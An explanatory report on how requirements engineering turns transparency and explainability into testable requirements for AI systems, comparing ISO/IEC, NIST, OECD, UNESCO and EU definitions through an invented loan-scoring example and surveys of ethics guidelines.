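# Transparency and Explainability as Quality Requirements for AI Systems

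## What a quality requirement is, with a loan-scoring example

Ethics guidelines, technical standards and laws demand two qualities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, transparency and explainability. Roughly, a system is transparent if the people with a stake in it get relevant information about it, and explainable if a given audience can understand why it behaved as it did. A development team needs more than these words to build either quality, and an auditor needs more to check it. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system has to do and be, provides a method for turning the words into requirements that a team can implement and an outsider can test.

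### What requirements engineers do

A requirement is a capability or property that a system must have. In *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, the vocabulary for a professional certificate in the field, Glinz (2025) describes the goal of requirements engineering as understanding what stakeholders want and lowering the risk of delivering a system that does not provide it. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the system's decisions or is affected by them, including people who never use the system.

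The work starts with elicitation, which means finding out what stakeholders need from interviews, surveys, documents and existing systems. Asking stakeholders directly can overstate their needs. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "why-not mentality" in which users asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they don't think of the downsides. A survey in which 90% of users say they want explanations is therefore weak evidence that 90% need them. The paper also cites an earlier industrial comparison in which interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent, while surveys collected the most needs overall, with more repetition.

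Next, the engineers write down each need unambiguously. Where demands conflict, the stakeholders negotiate. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, place several questions about explainability at this stage, including what to do if explanation is impossible and how much uncertainty people will tolerate. Stakeholders also have to negotiate over the drawbacks of transparency. Hosseini, Shahri and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations for transparency requirements engineering*, name information overload, bias and unnecessary pressure on stakeholders.

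Validation is checking whether the written requirements match what the stakeholders need, and verification is checking whether the finished system meets those requirements. A system can pass verification and still be useless to the people it was built for if the team wrote down the wrong requirements.

### Functional and quality requirements

A functional requirement concerns a result or behaviour that a function of the system provides, while a quality requirement concerns how well, or in what manner, the system works. *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (2026) uses an online service as an example. Being able to register a new user is a functional requirement, and responding to the registration within 2 seconds is a quality requirement. Other qualities include reliability, security and usability. Many authors call quality requirements "non-functional requirements", though Glinz's glossary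 also uses that term for constraints, which limit the possible solutions further than the functions and qualities do.

Engineers often call a requirement functional if it states what the system does and non-functional if it states how the system does it. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz calls this rule of thumb too coarse and shows why by wording one security demand in three ways. The table paraphrases the three wordings and adds the kind of check each one permits.

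| Wording of the demand | Kind, going by the wording | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The system prevents unauthorised access to customer data | Quality | No direct way; people's judgement, prototypes, or a breakdown into finer goals |
| An unauthorised person's chance of getting at the data is below 1 in 100,000 | Quality | Measurement |
| The database admits only users with an authorised name and password | Function | Review, test or formal proof |

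All three are about security, but the last one looks like a functional requirement. Glinz therefore classifies a requirement by the reason someone stated it. If that reason was a quality, such as security, the requirement is a quality requirement, however it is worded.

The point matters for transparency and explainability because teams usually build functions to provide them, such as a notice, a web page, or a button that displays reasons. Testers can confirm in a minute that the button works, but its purpose is to help people understand the reasons, and that has to be checked separately.

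### Why nobody can test "the system shall be transparent"

"The system shall be transparent" belongs with the first row of the table because it names a quality but offers no way to verify it. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) observes that stakeholders tend to talk like this, using words such as "fast" or "secure". "Fast" is easy to make verifiable because everyone agrees to measure speed in units of time. Most other qualities have no agreed measure, so Glinz concludes that eliciting a quality always includes getting the stakeholders to agree on how to measure it.

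*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) describes a case that shows what goes wrong without that agreement. A car's navigation system leads the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity. The detour looks senseless, but the system has received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer can find the accident in the message log and declare the system transparent. An average driver, for whom the log is too long and too technical, can declare it opaque. Neither is wrong, because the requirement didn't specify an addressee, the person or group the information is meant for.

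An invented breakdown for the driver could have two parts:

- Whenever the system routes around a reported accident, the map shows a symbol at the place of the accident before the car reaches the exit. Testers replay 100 recorded traffic messages and accept the system only if the symbol appears in time for all 100.
- Of 50 drivers who have never used the system, at least 45 name the accident when a tester asks them why the route left the freeway.

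Each part contains an acceptance criterion, which is a stated test and threshold for deciding whether the requirement is met. If 44 drivers name the accident, the system fails, and nobody has to debate the meaning of "transparent". A system can also meet one criterion and fail the other. The symbol may appear on time in every replay and still puzzle most drivers, so a team that tests only whether it appears on time won't learn whether drivers understand it.

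The figure of 45 and the choice of drivers over mechanics come from negotiation, not from the meaning of "transparent". Neither criterion covers the data that the car collects about its driver, which another stakeholder may have had in mind. For such reasons, do Prado Leite, in *Software Transparency*, calls transparency a "fuzzy concept" and treats it as a softgoal, a goal that a system can meet well enough but never completely. Meeting a goal well enough is called "satisficing" it, a term that goes back to Herbert Simon. Passing every criterion is then good evidence of transparency in the respects that the stakeholders agreed on, but not evidence of transparency in other respects.

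A requirement can also be too precise. Obaidi and colleagues warn that underspecified explainability requirements lead to solutions that are inconsistent or hard to validate, and that overspecified ones can become infeasible. A number in a requirement helps only if testing it is practical. To confirm the security figure of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, for example, testers would need about 300,000 independent break-in attempts without a single success.

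### Why learned models made the two qualities pressing

In conventional software, a programmer writes the decision rule. If a program refuses a loan because debts exceed 40% of income, someone can find the line of code responsible and ask the programmer, or the programmer's manager, why it is there. A learned model has no such line. Its developers choose the data, the type of model and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the outputs fit the examples. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) notes that data, rather than specifications, can drive parts of such a system. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is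 a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". The researchers trained small language models with most of the connections forced to zero, and in these they could isolate the few parts that decide whether a quoted piece of Python text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. However, the models were built for this purpose, the behaviour was very simple, and large parts of the models' computation remained uninterpreted. Some learned models, such as a formula with five weights, are far easier to read, but a person could print every parameter of a large model and still not find a reason for its decision that they could give to someone.

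### A short history

People wanted programs that could explain themselves before these models existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists) that advised physicians on infectious diseases. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes an explanation program that justified the actions of MYCIN's consultation program. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Shortliffe and Buchanan held that users would accept MYCIN only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues likewise expected experts and laypeople to accept a program more readily if it could explain what it did.

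When MYCIN asked for information, the physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, and could keep typing it to follow the chain of rules up to the overall goal of the consultation. This worked because people had written the rules, so showing a rule came close to giving a reason. Researchers who later reused the facility for teaching were surprised by how little it helped students. The rules left out much of the strategy and background knowledge behind them, and students, unlike specialists, could not supply what was missing.

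Transparency came to requirements engineering separately, from politics. Do Prado Leite drew on social scientists' work on openness in democratic societies and reasoned that citizens would demand the same openness from software as records and procedures became digital. Do Prado Leite and Cappelli (2010), in an article also titled *Software Transparency*, called it a new concern for developers and tied it to the citizen's right to know how public services work. They broke transparency down into smaller characteristics that engineers could work with, but few engineers used the breakdown at first. In 2016, Hosseini and colleagues still found transparency little explored in software engineering.

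Explainability followed in 2019, when Köhl, Baum and colleagues, in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, placed it among the qualities that engineers elicit, specify and verify, and defined it in relation to a particular audience. That year, Bohlender and Köhl complained that researchers were trying to build explainable systems without agreeing on what makes a system explainable. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, connected explainability with a growing need for transparency in software decisions.

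Progress since then has been slow. Ahmad and colleagues collected 43 studies on requirements engineering for AI, published between 2010 and mid-2021, and found that most of the empirical ones dealt with self-driving vehicles and data requirements, while explainability was among the neglected subjects. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) wrote that explainability was "slowly" establishing itself as a quality requirement. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) was still comparing existing definitions to synthesise unified ones, and Obaidi and colleagues report that teams often write explainability requirements ad hoc. An engineer asked for explainability today probably won't find an agreed wording to copy.

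### The loan example

The running example is invented, with round figures. A bank receives 20,000 loan applications a year. Its developers trained a model on records of past loans, and the model scores each application using 40 input features, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The bank refuses 30% of applications, or 6,000 a year, and approves the other 14,000. Over 250 working days, that averages 80 applications and 24 refusals a day. Spending ten minutes explaining each refusal would take staff 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job.

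Four parties have a stake in the scoring. Refused applicants know their own finances but nothing about the model, and they see only the outcome. Most will deal with the system once or twice in their lives. Loan officers see applications and scores every day and talk to the applicants, but they did not build the model and cannot inspect it. An auditor from outside the development team examines thousands of decisions and has to judge whether the bank's account of the scoring is accurate. The developers trained the model and maintain it. They have the data, the code and every parameter, but when an officer asks why a particular application scored so low, they may still have no explanation that the officer could give the applicant.

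## Telling a transparency demand from an explainability demand

Suppose the auditor writes to the bank that its loan scoring "must become more transparent". The developers could respond by documenting the model's training data, error rates and intended use, or by adding reasons to the bank's refusal letters. These are separate projects with separate acceptance criteria, and the auditor's sentence doesn't specify which one the bank must do. Standards bodies have tried to define transparency and explainability separately, but they don't all distinguish them in the same way.

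### The ISO/IEC definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their technical specification on explainability, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines both transparency and explainability. The table breaks each definition into its parts.

| | Transparency | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
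| Content | "appropriate information about the system" | "the reasons for the system's behaviour" |
| Addressee | "relevant stakeholders" | "a given human audience" |
| What has to happen | Someone communicates the information | The system enables the audience to comprehend the reasons |
| Examples | Performance, limitations, design choices, data sources | The factors behind one decision; the rules behind all of them |

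Explainability adds the requirement that the audience understand what it is told. A bank can meet the transparency definition by sending every applicant an accurate page on the model's error rate, even if most of them can't make sense of it, but that page wouldn't meet the explainability definition. Transparency covers far more content, including data sources and known limitations, even when these don't explain anything the system did.

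Transparency requires disclosing only "appropriate" information, not everything about a system. ISO/IEC warn in a note that disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality, so withholding other customers' records does not make a bank less transparent. The definition does not specify what is appropriate in a given case, but a separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792, offers a taxonomy of information to choose from.

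ISO/IEC TS 6254 takes its definition of transparency from an older standard, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, but requires information to be "communicated" rather than "made available". The bank could meet the older requirement by putting a description of the model on a remote page of its website and waiting for people to find it. TS 6254 requires the description to reach them, for instance with the application form, though neither standard's wording requires them to understand it.

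"Behaviour" includes single decisions, relationships between decisions, and statistical properties of all the decisions together. If the auditor asks why the model refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants from other districts, that is a request for an explanation, even though it concerns no particular applicant.

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, an explanation can give either a rationale or a justification, as long as it is put in words that people understand. A rationale is what the system based its decision on, while a justification is information that would be enough to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. If a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with heavy debts and three missed payments, but reacted only to the missed payments, "Your debts are too high" could serve as a justification, since a careful lender might refuse on that ground, but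 it is not the rationale. A contract that only copies the definition therefore lets the bank give reasons that the model never used. A requirement writer who wants faithful explanations has to ask for rationales.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 adds in its overview that its concept of explainability "does not include transparency or AI literacy". It presents this as a decision about the document's scope, describes its concept as broader than some uses of the word and narrower than others, and mentions that some people call the same concept "interpretability". The exclusion determines how to read "explainability" in TS 6254, but not in a contract or guideline that never cites it.

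### NIST's what, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses three terms where ISO/IEC use two. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST calls them "distinct characteristics that support each other".

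For a refused applicant, with invented numbers, the answers might be:

- **What happened:** the model gave the application a score of 540, and the bank refuses everything below 600.
- **How:** the model combines 40 features, using weights that it learned from past loans.
- **Why:** three missed payments pulled the score down, and the bank takes them as a sign that the applicant may not repay.

Telling an applicant that missed payments were the reason for a decision would count as explainability under ISO/IEC's definition, while NIST counts it as interpretability. A supplier who promises "explainability" and means it in NIST's sense could argue that a general description of how the model works is enough, and that the applicant is owed no reason.

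The short formula also fits NIST's own account of transparency badly. NIST extends transparency to design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when, most of which did not "happen" in the system. NIST asks only that information be available to the people who interact with the system, which is closer to the older ISO/IEC wording than to "communicated".

NIST has changed its wording for these terms before and is now revising the 2023 framework. A draft taxonomy (NIST, 2021) tied transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability to whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. A contract that relies on NIST's terms should quote the intended definitions, because naming the framework doesn't establish which wording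 applies.

### Where quality models place the two

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is the quality model for AI systems, a list of characteristics and sub-characteristics that teams use to specify and evaluate quality. It consists of a model of the product itself and a model of quality in use, which is how well the product serves people in practice. Transparency is a sub-characteristic of usability in the product model and of satisfaction in the quality-in-use model.

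Neither model includes explainability as a sub-characteristic. ISO/IEC mention it in a note on societal and ethical risk, as one of about ten concerns, including fairness, privacy and labour practices. They mention it again in the clause on transparency, where they write that transparency can assist with explainability.

The 2025 draft revision, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulates as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, moves transparency to "interaction capability", the new name for usability, and also keeps it in the quality-in-use model. Explainability still has no entry or clause of its own and stays in the note on societal and ethical risk. The enquiry on the draft closed in March 2026, and the final standard has not yet appeared.

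The omission matters in practice because ISO/IEC intend the list for checking whether a set of requirements is complete. A bank that uses it this way will notice if it has forgotten transparency, but the list won't help it notice that it has forgotten explainability. The same committee wrote the quality model and TS 6254, so it knew about explainability. A team that works from the quality model should add explainability to its checklist.

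### Part of transparency, means to it, or separate

Outside the standards, many authors treat explainability as a part of transparency. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports that the transparency requirement in the 2019 guidelines of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI includes traceability, explainability and communication. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also counted efforts to increase explainability as references to transparency when they reviewed 84 ethics guidelines. They found transparency in 73 of them, but we can't tell from that figure how many call for explanations.

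The best argument for treating explainability as part of transparency starts from the ordinary meaning of the word "transparent". The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* takes two senses from the dictionary, an object one can see through and a process that people can justify because it is open to inspection. In both senses, transparency includes knowing how and why a model acted. Requirements engineers who follow do Prado Leite reach a similar result. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) calls software transparent if it provides information on what it does, how it works and why. It would be odd to call a bank transparent if it published its data, code and error rates but refused to tell applicants why it had turned them down.

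However, those who hold this view disagree about what transparency covers. The expert group's requirement covers the data and the business model as well as the system. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, define transparency as how accessible and understandable a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes are to people without a technical background, and call interpretability and explainability its two critical components. A statement about where the training data came from counts as transparency under the expert group's requirement but hardly counts under this definition. A team that puts both demands under one heading may also produce a stack of documents, tick off "transparency" and never give anyone a reason for the system's decisions. The breakdown in *A Never-Ending Story* guards against this to some extent, because it names understandability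 as one of five softgoals directly under transparency, with another 28 below those five.

Another group of requirements engineers regards explainability as a means to transparency. Chazette and Schneider argue that explanations help users understand why a system produced an outcome, which makes its decisions less opaque. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, and *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) take the same view. This view appeals to engineers because it requires the team to check whether explanations make the system more transparent, and lets the team drop them if something else works better.

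The survey evidence for this is modest. Chazette and Schneider asked people about explanations in software they used daily and matched the answers to the softgoals under transparency. The 107 respondents saw both benefits and drawbacks, and the researchers concluded that explanations can help or harm the qualities that transparency depends on. They recruited respondents through their own networks and asked for opinions, so the survey shows how users think explanations relate to transparency but did not measure whether any system became more transparent.

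A harder problem for this position is that transparency can also be a means to explainability. ISO/IEC 25059 describes transparency as assisting explainability, and NIST describes each as supporting the other. Documentation of the 40 features helps a loan officer understand a reason, which in turn helps the officer see what the documentation is about. If each can be a means to the other, "means to transparency" describes one use of explainability but can't define it. Some people also want reasons for their own purposes. An applicant who wants to know which debt to pay off first may not care whether the system as a whole becomes more transparent.

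ISO/IEC and NIST treat transparency and explainability as separate qualities. So does Chen (2024) in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the report of a meeting of regulators, practitioners and academics in Singapore. Chen acknowledges that some people see explainability as an integral part of transparency, but separates them because they differ in focus and purpose. Transparency gives people a general understanding of the entire system through notices that AI is in use and details of data, algorithms and risks. Explainability concerns the reasoning behind particular outcomes and helps people challenge a decision or find an error. Chen argues that separating the two makes it easier to see the obstacles to each.

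Transparency and explainability aren't completely separate either, since a reason for a refusal is itself information about the system. When the bank tells the applicant about the missed payments, it becomes slightly more transparent. The same information can serve both qualities, but each has different criteria for success.

That difference is enough to favour writing separate requirements for transparency and explainability. An organisation that regards explainability as part of transparency, or as a means to it, loses nothing by doing so, because it can file both requirements under one heading. With a single requirement for both, an organisation may not discover until the audit that one of them is missing.

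### A test in two questions

The definitions suggest a way to sort demands. Transparency can exist without reasons, and explainability can exist without any other disclosure, so one can imagine withholding each in turn and ask the person who made the demand whether the rest would do:

- **The information question:** Would information about the system satisfy the demand even if the bank gave no reasons for the system's behaviour?
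- **The reasons question:** Would reasons that the addressee understands satisfy the demand even if the bank disclosed nothing else?

| Information alone would do | Reasons alone would do | What the demand is for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Transparency | "Tell applicants that a model scores them, and what data it uses." |
| No | Yes | Explainability | "Tell me why you refused my application." |
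| No | No | Both, or something else | "Tell me what data the model learned from, and why it refuses so many self-employed people." |
| Yes | Yes | Not settled yet | "Give refused applicants something to go on, so that fewer of them complain." |

If both answers are no, the demand may concern neither transparency nor explainability, so the engineer should ask whether information and reasons together would be enough. If not, the demand is about something else, such as fairness or accuracy. For example, an applicant who says "stop counting payments I missed ten years ago" wants a different rule, which information and reasons can't provide.

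If the person answers yes to both questions, they have usually named a purpose and left the method open. A clear leaflet about the scoring might reduce complaints, and so might giving reasons in the letters. The engineer can then choose between them by comparing costs and trying them out, and should record which one the bank has chosen, because the acceptance criterion depends on it.

The wording of a demand does not reliably show which kind it is. The auditor who wrote that the scoring "must become more transparent" may say, when asked, that a full account of the training data and error rates would be enough. Then the bank must provide documentation but does not have to change the letters. If the auditor instead wants applicants to know why they were turned down, the word "transparent" was misleading, and the bank must provide explanations.

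### Four versions of the loan scoring

The same distinction applies to finished systems. Suppose first that the bank publishes its full model, all three million weights (an invented number), and nothing else. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on large language models, counts disclosed parameters as transparency and treats explainability separately. A technically skilled auditor could recompute any score and confirm that the published model is the one behind the refusals. But people can't usually get reasons out of so many parameters, as ISO/IEC and Chen both point out, so the disclosure gives the auditor some transparency without giving anyone explainability. It probably doesn't even give applicants transparency, since a file they can't use is hardly "appropriate information". Chen also warns that too much disclosure may expose trade secrets or let attackers reconstruct training data.

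In another version, the bank keeps the model secret but writes to each refused applicant: "You missed three payments in the past twelve months. Without them, we would have approved your loan." Applicants understand the letter and know what to change. If the reason is true, the system is explainable to them with respect to this decision. It still has almost no transparency, because nobody outside the bank knows what data the model learned from, how often it errs, or even that a model was involved. This lack of transparency begins to damage explainability because applicants cannot tell whether the reason is true unless someone with access to the model or its records checks it.

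A bank that provides both qualities would publish a readable account of the model's purpose, data and error rates. Its letters would also give reasons that applicants understand and an auditor can check against the model. The bank would need a separate test for each quality. For example, one could check whether the published account is complete and has reached the applicants, and the other could have applicants retell the reasons. Passing both tests would not make the scoring good. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, and a clearly explained refusal can still be wrong.

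In the last version, the applicant gets a single line: "We are unable to offer you a loan." Chen describes such a case, in which an applicant called Alice supplies all the required information and receives a rejection without explanation. Alice can't improve her chances next time, and if the model learned a bias from its training data, the bias may go on affecting other applicants. Chen uses the case to argue for explainability, and a list of the main factors in the decision would help Alice. To investigate the possible bias, an auditor would also need data on the refusals and on how the bank trained the model, because one applicant's reasons reveal little about a pattern across thousands of decisions.

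### Where the test gives no clear answer

Some disclosures also give reasons. If the bank replaces its model with a formula of five weights and publishes it, a loan officer can see why an application scored low. TS 6254 calls this intrinsic interpretability, the property of a model that holds its decision process in an intelligible form. The information question can't classify the demand here, because the bank can't disclose the information without also disclosing the reasons. The same problem arises with a list of the features that weigh most across all applications. ISO/IEC give features as an example of transparency information, and a list of features that determine the outputs as an example of a global explanation, one that covers the model as a whole. In these cases the demand is easier to classify by its acceptance criterion. It is a transparency demand if the stakeholder would be satisfied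 with receiving the list, and an explainability demand if people have to be able to use the list to account for a score.

The machine learning literature also uses "transparency" in a different sense. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) summarises Lipton's (2018) taxonomy, in which one aspect of transparency is decomposability and another concerns the learning algorithm. These are properties of the model and its training, and they don't require developers to disclose anything. A developer who understands transparency this way may respond to a transparency demand by building a simpler model when the auditor expected a document.

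The answers can also depend on the addressee. For example, an engineer could read the navigation system's message log, but an average driver could not. Whoever applies the test therefore has to ask both questions separately for each group, and the same artefact may satisfy an explainability demand from one group but only a transparency demand from another.

The reasons question is whether understood reasons would satisfy someone. A more serious difficulty is that an applicant may be satisfied with a reason that played no part in the decision. TS 6254 says that where several paths lead from input to output, an explanation for an end user can pick out what the user is able to control, and in doing so can favour comprehension over faithfulness. That may be sensible for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but it could harm one who wants to contest the refusal, because the appeal would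 attack the wrong ground. Before asking the reasons question, the engineer should find out whether the person needs reasons that are true of the model or only reasons that are useful.

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) rejects the distinction between transparency and explainability demands. Under its definition, a system is transparent to a role, such as candidate, recruiter or auditor, if the system's structure contains the answers to that role's legitimate questions. "Why was I rejected?" is then a transparency question like any other. The paper deliberately sets aside whether the recipient would understand the answer, on the ground that a clear presentation is useless if the system holds no answer to present. It applies this approach to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before integrating it.

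Their argument shows a gap in the two-question test, which assumes that the bank has true reasons to give. Suppose the bank buys a single credit rating for each applicant from an outside agency, feeds it to the model, and never sees the entries used to calculate it. An applicant asks which entry lowered the score. The test correctly classifies this as an explainability demand, but the bank's system doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. Brännström and colleagues warn that explanation methods applied to such a system produce approximations at best and misleading answers at worst. The bank would have to get the entries from the agency, or tell the applicant that it cannot answer and who might be able to.

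## What AI ethics guidelines ask for

Demands like the auditor's often start in an AI ethics guideline, a document in which a public body, company or association sets out how people should build and use AI. Guidelines are voluntary, but once a bank has adopted one, its developers have to turn the text into something they can build. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "ethical requirements" for requirements that people derive from ethical principles or codes. To derive one, an engineer works out which quality a sentence in the guideline is about, then looks for what the sentence leaves open: who should learn what, when, and how well they should understand it.

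### How the main texts arrange the two qualities

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, presented its guidelines in April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official summary, lists seven requirements for a trustworthy system, including transparency. The transparency requirement covers explainability, traceability and communication. Traceability means keeping records that link a decision to the data and model behind it. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

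After organisations piloted a first version, the group published a final list of self-assessment questions, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). It has six questions on traceability, five on communication and only two on explainability. The explainability questions are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions. To answer the second question, an organisation has to ask people and can't just point to a document, but the group sets no pass mark.

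The group introduces these questions by saying that people directly and indirectly affected by a decision must, as far as possible, understand it so that they can contest it. The questions mention only "users", who in the case of the loan scoring are the loan officers. A bank that briefed its officers and surveyed them every month could truthfully answer yes to both questions even if the 6,000 applicants it refuses each year learned nothing about the decision. Anyone deriving requirements from the list should start from the group's stated purpose as well as its questions.

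The group also accepts that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "blackboxes" it asks instead for traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities. These measures may be the best a bank can do with some models, but they give an applicant information about the system rather than a reason for the decision, so the bank should record the explainability demand as unmet.

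The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, covers both qualities under one heading, "Transparency and explainability". It calls on those who develop or operate AI to provide meaningful information so that people can understand AI systems in general, know when they are dealing with one, understand an outcome, and challenge it. The first two aims mainly require transparency, the third requires explainability, and the fourth may require both.

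The OECD revised the principle's wording in 2024. The 2019 version tied "plain and easy-to-understand" information about factors and logic to challenging an outcome, so the bank owed it to applicants who wanted to challenge a refusal. The 2024 version extends that information to everyone affected, including the 14,000 applicants whom the bank approves each year, and adds the sources of the data. But the bank now owes it only "where feasible and useful". The new text helps a bank that finds explanations expensive, and it helps an approved applicant who wants to know how the model arrived at the score if the bank agrees that an answer would be useful. If a contract cites the principle without a date, the parties could dispute which version applies.

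In 2024 the OECD also moved traceability from robustness, security and safety, where it had been since 2019, to accountability. The EU expert group puts it under transparency. A team that reads only the transparency sections would therefore find record-keeping in the EU text but miss it in the OECD text.

In the OECD's commentary *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency starts with disclosing that AI is in use. It also includes enabling people to understand how developers train the system and how it operates, which is more than ISO/IEC's definition requires. Explainability concerns a particular outcome rather than the system in general, and means enabling the people affected by that outcome to understand how the system arrived at it.

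The OECD commentary suggests several things an explanation could contain. The bank could give an applicant the main factors in the decision, the factors that determined the outcome, the data and logic behind it, or the reason a similar-looking application had a different result. The OECD also notes that explainability may reduce accuracy if developers have to reduce the model to a few variables that people can understand. It may also harm privacy or security, and may add expense that burdens small companies most.

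UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics also puts transparency and explainability under one heading. It describes transparency as giving appropriate information to the respective addressees, which is close to ISO/IEC's wording, and explainability as making outcomes intelligible. If a decision affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, UNESCO asks for a meaningful explanation and counts the outcome as transparent only if one is given. It isn't obvious whether this applies to a refused home loan, since the applicant can apply again next year but may have lost the house to another buyer by then.

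UNESCO and the OECD also differ in emphasis on disclosing source code and datasets. According to the OECD's commentary, transparency does not generally extend to disclosing code or proprietary datasets. UNESCO holds that it may require sharing them where there is a serious threat to human rights. If an auditor suspected that a bank's model discriminates and cited UNESCO to request the training data, the bank could cite the OECD to refuse.

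Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, proposed a principle of "explicability", which covers accountability as well as transparency and explainability. They defined it by two questions: how does it work, and who is responsible for the way it works? They arrived at it by comparing six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, with the four commonly used in bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The four fitted surprisingly well, but they did not cover people's ability to understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them. All six documents called for this, under names that included "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility".

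Floridi and Cowls argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. For example, people have to understand what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm, and justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable when something goes wrong. An engineer still has to treat intelligibility and accountability as separate requirements. A bank that refuses a loan could name its head of lending in the letter, which would help an applicant who wants to complain but wouldn't explain the refusal. Floridi and Cowls also want systems to be intelligible both to non-experts, such as business customers, and to experts, such as product designers, and one explanation is unlikely to serve both.

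### What reviews of many guidelines found

In 2019, Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 AI ethics guidelines. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them, though no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines differed on what organisations should disclose. Suggestions included the use of AI, source code, how the organisation uses data, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, its possible impact and investments in AI. They also differed on how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies.

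Only three of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed were written specifically for developers or designers. Another 27 addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuer's own circle, such as its members or employees, and 13 named no audience. Most of the documents came from rich countries, including 20 from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. None in the sample was issued separately by an African or South American country.

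Later reviews used larger samples. The Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents and found growing agreement on the five principles that were most common in the 2019 count (transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy). As in the 2019 count, no principle appeared in every document. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents and put its classification of them into a free online tool. A requirements engineer can infer from such counts that a stakeholder will probably ask for transparency, but the counts are much less help in finding out what the stakeholder means by it.

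### What sixteen organisations promised

Balasubramaniam and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland studied how 16 organisations use the terms "transparency" and "explainability" in their AI ethics guidelines. The steering group of Finland's AI programme had invited enterprises to write such guidelines in late 2018, and the researchers looked for organisations that had published theirs. Nine of the 16 were professional services or software companies. Five sold to consumers: two telecommunications companies, a retailer, a banking group and an electricity transmission operator. Two were public bodies responsible for taxes and social security. Thirteen were Finnish and three were global companies.

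The researchers collected texts, slides and videos from the organisations' websites. One of them went through the material line by line, marking each quality that an organisation named, and a colleague reviewed the result. Both researchers then separately coded the passages on transparency and explainability word by word. They looked for the reasons given for transparency and for four parts of an explainability requirement, taken from an earlier definition by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith: the addressee, the aspect, the context and the explainer. They settled disagreements in meetings, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed.

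Fourteen of the 16 organisations had guidelines on transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of transparency. The fourteenth didn't mention explainability, so no organisation in the sample treated it as a separate quality. The table shows what the guidelines specified.

| Question | Answers, with the number of organisations |
|---|---|
| Why be transparent? | To build or keep trust (5); to support security (2); to allow scrutiny or an assessment of the effects on society (2); to separate AI decisions from mere recommendations (1); to reduce unfairness (1) |
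| To whom? | Customers (7); users (4); employees (1); developers (1); partners and stakeholders (1) |
| About what? | Data (5); role and capabilities (4); inputs and outputs (4); purpose (2); how and why the organisation uses AI (2); behaviour or working principles (2); algorithms and inner workings (2); limitations (2) |
| In what situation? | When using the system (4), building it (1), testing it (1) or auditing it (1) |
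| Who explains? | The AI system itself (1); a separate tool (1) |

The numbers are small because most organisations left most of the questions open. Only two indicated who or what would do the explaining, and the one that proposed explainability tools gave no examples. Ten gave a reason for wanting transparency. The most common reason was trust, though an organisation's hope for trust is not evidence that its customers will trust it.

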